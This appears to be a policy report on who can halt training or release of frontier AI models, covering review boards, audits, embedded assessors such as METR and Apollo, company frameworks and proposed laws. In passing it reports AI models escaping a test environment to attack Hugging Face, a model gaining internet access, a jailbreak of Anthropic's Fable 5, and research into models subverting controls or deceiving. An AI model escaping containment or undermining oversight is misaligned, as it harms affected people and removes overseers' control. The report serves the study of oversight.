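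A contract can require the company to follow an external board's decisions. But if the company breaks it, a court may only make the company pay compensation, which would not stop a release. Rights based on the company's charter or a special class of shares would be firmer, but few companies are likely to give away that much control.

A board is more independent if it chooses its own new members, if the company cannot remove members for their decisions, and if it is funded several years in advance. The voting rules also matter, because a deadlocked board would stop a release that requires its approval but not one that it has to vote to block.

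Members of a purely advisory board can make their objections public or resign. Nine of the 11 members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning can embarrass a company, but it also removes the people most willing to object from the board.

Most of these designs would allow review at the time of release, but a model can do damage before then if the developer's own staff or systems use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposed a separate board for this internal deployment. A team inside the company would supervise the model's use and report to the board, which would make the final decision. The board could consist of independent experts, though the company would appoint them.

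### Auditors who report to the directors

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, proposed internal auditors for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The auditors would check whether a company's safety controls work, but would not decide whether to approve a model. They would report to the board of directors, so the managers responsible for the controls could not simply withhold bad findings. Listed companies and financial firms already have auditors like this.

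The auditors could test a model directly, for example by checking whether its filters block dangerous answers. They could also check who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or whether executives skipped a required safety sign-off. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of the model to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Checks on how the company makes decisions stay useful for longer but can miss technical failures. The credit bureau Equifax, for example, had documented policies for handling risks and incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known security holes unpatched.

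Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, one developer would release about three models between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding six-to-eight-week rapid reviews and continuous automated checks.

They favor a chief auditor on the company's staff who can bring in outside specialists. An outside firm would look more independent, but the company would have to share very sensitive information with it. Employees could work inside the company's security system, though outsiders might doubt that they would judge their own company's work impartially.

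The auditors' findings will matter only if the directors act on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of 12 developers had a board-level committee overseeing risk, and that chief executives had substantial discretion in most decisions about whether to go ahead. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have their risk controls assessed and to report the results to the directors or an equivalent body, but directors who receive a damning report can still let the release proceed.

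### A veto over military use

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose committees that could veto the transfer or deployment of an AI system if it carried a credible risk of military use, surveillance aimed at marginalized groups, or violations of international law. They argue that AI researchers already write plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments, but rarely have the authority to stop anyone from turning their work into weapons. People from the affected communities would have the same voting power as technical experts. The proposal also includes an appeals process and protection from retaliation.

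The proposal would not need a new law. A university could license facial recognition software on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance without the university's approval, and keep the right to audit the buyer. Funders, conferences and online repositories could set their own conditions. It is not entirely clear whether the veto would extend to publication. Sahoo and colleagues say it should not, but their sample grant condition requires a committee to review some research before anyone publishes it.

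They illustrate the case for a veto with a simple model in which responsibility weakens as more organizations share it. If *n* organizations are involved and each has a probability *α* of coordinating with the others, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*. With their default values of six organizations and a probability of 0.95, the share is about 13 percent. They set the share at 100 percent when there is a veto, so the improvement is an assumption of the model and does not show that a veto would work.

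Sahoo and colleagues also cite IRBs as a successful precedent and say that federal rules protect them from retaliation. Both claims are too generous. The Common Rule does not protect members' seats or jobs, and evidence on how well IRBs protect people is limited.

The veto would be most useful against a company that depends on a university's software or a funder's money. A developer that trains its own model and sells it directly to an army may not need either.

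### Stanford's experiment with grant money

In 2020 Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review, which considers harm to society instead of harm to research subjects. Researchers seeking money from the university's AI institute must describe their project's risks and how they will reduce them. At least two professors, usually from different fields, read each proposal and may ask for changes. The institute releases the money only after the review is complete, but it keeps the final decision on funding.

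The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked the researchers behind all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. As with IRBs, the lack of refusals doesn't show that the review was lax. But at least one panelist had wanted to veto several projects.

In a survey of the researchers with small grants, 58 percent of those who responded said the review had influenced their project's design. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers were judging their own behavior and nobody had recorded beforehand what they planned to do about ethics. A few had also applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not respond, and if the review influenced none of those projects, the true figure would be roughly 38 percent.

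The interview results were less impressive than the survey results. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made, though six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work. One engineering team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy.

The panel's written comments may be better evidence that the review added something. On 26 of the 35 small grants, panelists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues noticed that some early applicants named a risk only to argue that it was unlikely, so they changed the form to require applicants to say what they would do about each risk.

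By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. It had found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 percent of the institute's projects. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized while filling in the form that someone could use it to design poisons. The team proposed to publicize the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger safeguards. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel for help.

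This kind of review works because researchers need grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make review a condition of something else its teams want, such as permission to hire. At a frontier developer, access to computing power might work better, since nobody can train a large model without it. But the Stanford panel reviewed university projects averaging about $400,000, so its experience is weak evidence of whether a company would let reviewers delay its main product.

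### What made company review boards matter

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, studied boards already operating inside organizations. In 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them, including everyone who worked in health care or for a financial company, were at organizations with a board or similar committee that reviewed algorithms.

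Five of the eight boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The three that could not included the only board at a technology company. The two finance boards reviewed every model, and one interviewee said a low-risk model might get approval almost instantly while a complex one took two weeks to a month. In health care, one approval process could last more than a year.

When asked what makes internal oversight of AI succeed, 10 interviewees mentioned fitting it into the organization's existing controls, six mentioned support from leaders, and six mentioned a culture already used to regulation. One said, in effect, that employees care if their boss does. The most common difficulty, raised by 13 interviewees, was tension with profits.

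None of the 17 thought an IRB was enough. Some pointed out that many data projects are exempt from IRB review and that IRBs are not set up to monitor an AI system for years after its release.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organization. But they relied on the opinions of a small group, recruited partly through personal contacts and conferences, and did not compare outcomes with and without a board. The organizations had no good measure of effectiveness either. Some counted reviews, and one treated the absence of public failures as success. The absence of failures would be a poor test for a frontier developer, because the worst accidents may be rare and even a careless board could go years without one.

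The stronger boards were in industries that regulators watch closely. A bank that must answer to a regulator for its models has a reason to listen to its own reviewers. An AI developer that copied the bank's review committee without facing similar outside pressure might end up with a much weaker one.

### Where the designs disagree

The table compares the proposals with the review that Stanford has tried.

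| Design | What it reviews | When | Who reviews | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subject review board | Research on customers | Before a project | Employees | Not specified |
| AI research review committee | AI projects | Before a project | Local committee, plus a federal one for the riskiest work | Locally yes, federally unclear |
| Ethics board | Policies, projects or releases | Varies | Employees or outsiders | Depends on its legal form |
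| Internal deployment board | Internal use of a model | Before internal deployment | Possibly independent experts | Yes |
| Internal audit | Models, security and management | Usually yearly, with extra checks | Auditors reporting to directors | No |
| Protected veto | Risky transfers and deployments | Before transfer or use | Experts and affected communities | Yes |
| Stanford's review | Grant proposals | Before funding | Professors | No, the funder decides |

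The case for an advisory panel is that people may speak more openly to someone who is trying to help. Bernstein and colleagues wanted their panelists to act as coaches, though many ended up judging. Even so, most of the researchers they surveyed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. One medical researcher doubted that it should have much authority unless it also faced consequences for approving something harmful. As several interviewees suggested, a panel can coach first and refuse only if that fails. Without the power to refuse, it has little recourse when billions of dollars depend on a company's release.

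Outside reviewers are not automatically independent, as the history of commercial IRBs shows. If the developer chooses and pays them, they too may worry about losing the work. Inside reviewers have better access to information but more to fear from their managers. Having employees gather the evidence and outsiders make the decision could ease both problems if someone other than the developer appointed the outsiders.

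Reviewing projects one at a time also leaves gaps. A committee might correctly judge that a model is safe to release and never learn that dozens of employees could copy its weights. An audit of the whole company could reveal that, along with any projects managers had started without telling the committee. But an annual audit might come months after a dangerous model was put into use. A developer would need both kinds of review, and the auditors would have to be free to examine the committee's decisions.

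## Who can stop a model at an AI developer today?

Executives or internal councils at the leading American AI developers usually decide whether to train or release a model. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release, but the outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot. California's law on frontier AI does not require a developer to get anyone's approval first.

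### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board

OpenAI's main internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its safety leaders. The group studies the evidence on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. It can then recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the full *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it.

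The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the next level, Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

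OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the Critical level and which safeguards would allow work to resume. It may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. The 2025 framework covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer one includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If it considers the risk acceptable, it must write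 down why, taking into account the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group, whose role is still advisory.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, has more power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions on OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. Under the terms Delaware published, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

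The attorneys general did not get the power to halt a release themselves. But OpenAI made its commitments to state officials, so they would be harder to drop than an ordinary company policy. The terms mention halting releases but do not mention training runs, though the committee could perhaps argue that stopping a run is one way to reduce a model's risks.

The committee had four members in late 2025. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but not on the company's. Kolter told the Associated Press that November that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

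#### New rules for training and internal use

Most of these rules were about releasing models. In the fall of 2026, after a model under development had caused trouble, OpenAI began writing more rules for the stages before release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize the practice. Its guidelines covered technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

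OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page described as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

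Reviewing models before internal use fills a gap, but OpenAI conducts these reviews itself. The 35-second stop allows a quick halt once someone at the company decides to make one.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, both company insiders. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause training if a model became too capable for its safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that unilateral promise, as *Time* reported. Under the new version, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Executives can satisfy a rule that depends on two of their own judgments much more easily than one that depends on a test result.

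Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trust could in principle replace directors who let executives take reckless risks, but that would be a slow way to stop a model, and the trustees have no direct vote on a release.

Anthropic publishes risk reports and has asked outsiders to review several of them. One reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. It reached this view after reading a private version of the report and other confidential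 data.

An early warning threshold is useful only if someone notices when a model crosses it. METR told the public that Anthropic might have missed such a crossing, but it could not make the company change its assessment.

Google DeepMind's internal governance bodies include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), staff test models for dangerous abilities and prepare a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of such an ability. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases the model to the public. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same review is also required before large-scale internal use.

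A Google council has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the council's approval is a condition of release. But the council's members work for Google, and Google can rewrite the framework.

| Developer | Who reviews? | Who decides? | Who can overrule the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, and for releases its Safety and Security Committee |
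| Anthropic | Employees, with outside reviews of some risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which the trust can elect |
| Google DeepMind | Employees who test the model and write the safety case | Internal councils | Google's senior management |

### Boards that companies dissolved or bypassed

The best-known outside ethics council at a large AI developer lasted nine days. On March 26, 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the whole council on April 4, before it had met.

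Google's management created the council and ended it. The episode shows how easily a company can close a board that exists only by its permission, though we can learn little from it about whether the members would have given good advice.

A majority of Axon's ethics board advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. In 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced Taser drones for schools anyway, then paused the project within days. Resignations from the board and public criticism may well have influenced the pause, but the decision was still Smith's.

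A more serious case involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, that was supposed to approve major releases in advance. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it. Kevin Roose reported the test in *The New York Times* in June 2024, relying partly on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that it had, and said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it afterward.

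OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by chance. According to Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal* (2025), an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents, she found approval for only one.

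Microsoft decided to run the test, and there is no sign that it suffered any penalty for skipping the review. Reviewing the test afterward could not protect people who had already used the model. The safety board may also have found it hard to object by then, since refusing would have meant saying that its two parent companies had already made a mistake.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also paused some of its own training, as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. Axios described it as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed a slowdown to this incident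 and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced this pause before it had established that Astra was at the Critical level. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra was its first model at that level and said the model needed stronger safeguards. The company therefore acted on a warning sign before its own rules clearly required it to, which counts in its favor. It later released the model.

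The second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It published its guidelines on safety cases during that pause.

OpenAI chose when each pause began and ended and how much work it covered. At Johns Hopkins in 2001, a federal office ordered the halt and set the conditions for lifting it. The pauses show that a frontier developer can stop training for a week or more when its leaders think it should. We don't yet have an example of a reviewer stopping a run that the leaders wanted to continue.

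#### The dispute over the preparedness team

Between the Hugging Face attack and the first pause, OpenAI reorganized the staff who assess its most serious risks. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had studied whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the *Financial Times* report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

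The two accounts are closer than they sound. In both, senior people are responsible for separate kinds of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. It is unclear whether a single team still examines all the risks together. Constantin thought that none did, though Jain might fill that role. This matters to the Safety Advisory Group because it depends on employees for its evidence. An independent board might have objected to a reorganization of its main source of information a few weeks after a serious accident, but at OpenAI the decision was management's.

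### METR's staff at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. The idea gained support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared these outsiders to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

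In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

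*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. The company also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

The first results showed how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether they affected important findings, and it published a table of the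 evidence it could and could not discuss.

That arrangement is much better than a secret report because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it found. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would not be a meaningful check, because it had too few people and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

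Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but they don't cover friendships. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It has also said that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence against the fear that it would be too polite. However, Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. The supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish a warning or leave.

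### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access." Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

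The table compares the arrangements. At OpenAI, the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six staff with employee-like access | Its conclusions, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | Two reports, with redactions |
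| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | A handful of models for six weeks | A report on released models only, with redactions |

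Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out to learn whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the model, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. If an assessor found that a model had been working against its developers, that finding would be more important than most safety test results.

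#### What the assessors can see and say

Most of the criticism has been about access. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

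Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is embarrassing. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and praised the choice of assessors, but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

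EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo had said OpenAI narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. An inconclusive report could do harm if OpenAI's customers take it as reassurance.

Transluce described the terms of its pilot, which was to begin in early December. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

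Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which led Mowshowitz to compare it to contract work. He also cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company that OpenAI might want to buy is not an ideal independent judge of OpenAI, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

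None of the published terms lets an assessor halt a training run or a release. Transluce comes closest, because it will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take a dispute directly to it. If Transluce found that OpenAI's safety tests were missing dangerous behavior, the committee could delay the next release. The public might never learn of the warning if it concerned a model that only OpenAI's staff use, because Transluce cannot publish results about such models.

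### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. They promised, among other things, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published a set of dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

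By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review whether it is keeping its promises.

The pledges are voluntary, and the published commitments do not give the auditor or the board committee power to stop a model. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing the work. The pledges could still have some effect, because companies such as Meta and SpaceX would have to bring in an outsider and present safety matters to a group of directors. Breaking a public promise to the president also carries a political risk, at least while the administration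 cares about the accord.

### What the law requires now

The main American law on frontier models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It does not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

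Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

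Under California law, a large developer that violates its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, so the state's attorney general could seek a penalty if OpenAI deployed a model whose risk it had judged unacceptable. But $1 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on its models. A company could also loosen its framework before a release, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

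European law is stronger on this point. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. But this power covers only what a company offers in Europe, so the developer could go on training the model or using it in its American offices.

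### What new laws would add

Several proposals would give an American government the power to block a model, but none of them was law in early December 2026.

On November 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom released a wide set of recommendations, including what CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) called a kill switch for dangerous releases. That would go well beyond SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The recommendations do not bind any company, and the governor would need the legislature to turn most such ideas into law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a successor would have to carry them out.

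Three proposals in Congress would go in a similar direction, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how early the government would get involved:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards, so the government would step in mainly when it found a model dangerous.
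- Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act most resembles the rules for new drugs, because a developer could not release a model without the government's approval. Under a law that only lets officials block a release, the model could go ahead unless the regulator found the danger in time. But approval before release would not by itself prevent an accident during training, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to preventing one, since its evaluators would already be inside the company and its limits could apply to models still in development.

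The SAFE AI Act is also the least advanced of the three. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Gomez and colleagues cited a pace of about one major model every 110 days. At that pace, a developer could release roughly five models in those 18 months.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could give every developer the same tests, so companies wouldn't each have to write their own. But unless a law required its approval before a release, a company could still release a model that failed.

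| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a release? | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | No, but it can penalize a company for breaking its own framework | No |
| European Union's AI Act | Law | Yes, in the European market | Not directly |
| California's November recommendations | Recommendations | Yes, if enacted | Depends on the eventual law |
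| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Yes, if the government finds the model dangerous | Depends on the final text |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Yes, by withholding approval | Depends on the final text |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Possibly, through limits on capability growth |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | Only if a law or contract made its decisions binding | Only on the same condition |

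## Would an AI review board have real authority over training and release?

An AI review board could have real authority, but probably only if a law required developers to submit their models to it and obey its refusals. AI companies' current advisory groups and outside assessors lack most of the five conditions a committee needs to stop a project. A law could supply all five, though some proposed laws would not.

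### Three arrangements compared

| Condition | Internal advisory group | Embedded outside assessor | Reviewer backed by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission is compulsory | Partly. Company policy requires it, but the company can change the policy | No. The company and the assessor agree on what to examine | Yes, for every model the law covers |
| A refusal binds management | No. Executives make the decision | No. The assessor can only warn or publish | Only if the law includes a power to block |
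| Bypassing the reviewer carries a penalty | Rarely. A state may fine a company that breaks its own published framework | Only bad publicity | Yes, though a small fine may not matter |
| Pay and tenure don't depend on approval | No. Members are employees and may own shares | Partly. Some take no fees, but the company can end their access | Yes for civil servants, no for auditors whom developers choose and pay |
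| The reviewer sees what it needs | Mostly. Members can use internal systems but depend on colleagues for evidence | Partly. The company limits access and can redact reports | Depends on inspection powers and skilled staff |

The internal group in the table resembles OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, not Google DeepMind's more powerful councils.

Compulsory review gives a board little authority if developers can release a model without its approval. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would evaluate them and could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concluded that this was not really a gate, and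 noted that it would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

A government can also block a model without properly reviewing it. On June 12, 2026, federal officials used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5, effectively worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who took no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The order was binding, but the government later lifted it without explaining what had made the model safe, and outsiders could not tell what standard the model had failed.

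Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that senior officials be able to order an immediate halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

### Conflicts of interest

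An IRB member who owns shares in a drug company cannot take part in reviewing its drug. If an AI developer applied the same rule to its safety staff, it might have nobody left to review its models, because AI developers often pay employees partly in shares. For example, a reviewer with $2 million of company stock would lose $100,000 by recommending a delay that lowered the share price by 5 percent. The company could pay its reviewers only in cash, but they would still depend on its managers for promotion.

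Outside assessors can avoid owning shares, but they have few possible clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If an auditing firm earned equal fees from all five, each would supply 20 percent of its income. ARI wants to cap the share of a firm's revenue that can come from any one developer, but this firm could not meet a cap below 20 percent unless it also found other kinds of clients. A commercial IRB with hundreds of customers can lose one much more easily.

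METR avoids part of this problem by not charging for its risk assessments. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need a developer's money, though it still needs access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

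Developers have also controlled what assessors publish. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's newer arrangement with Anthropic allows redactions but no veto. The terms improved quickly, but Anthropic could return to the old ones when it next negotiates.

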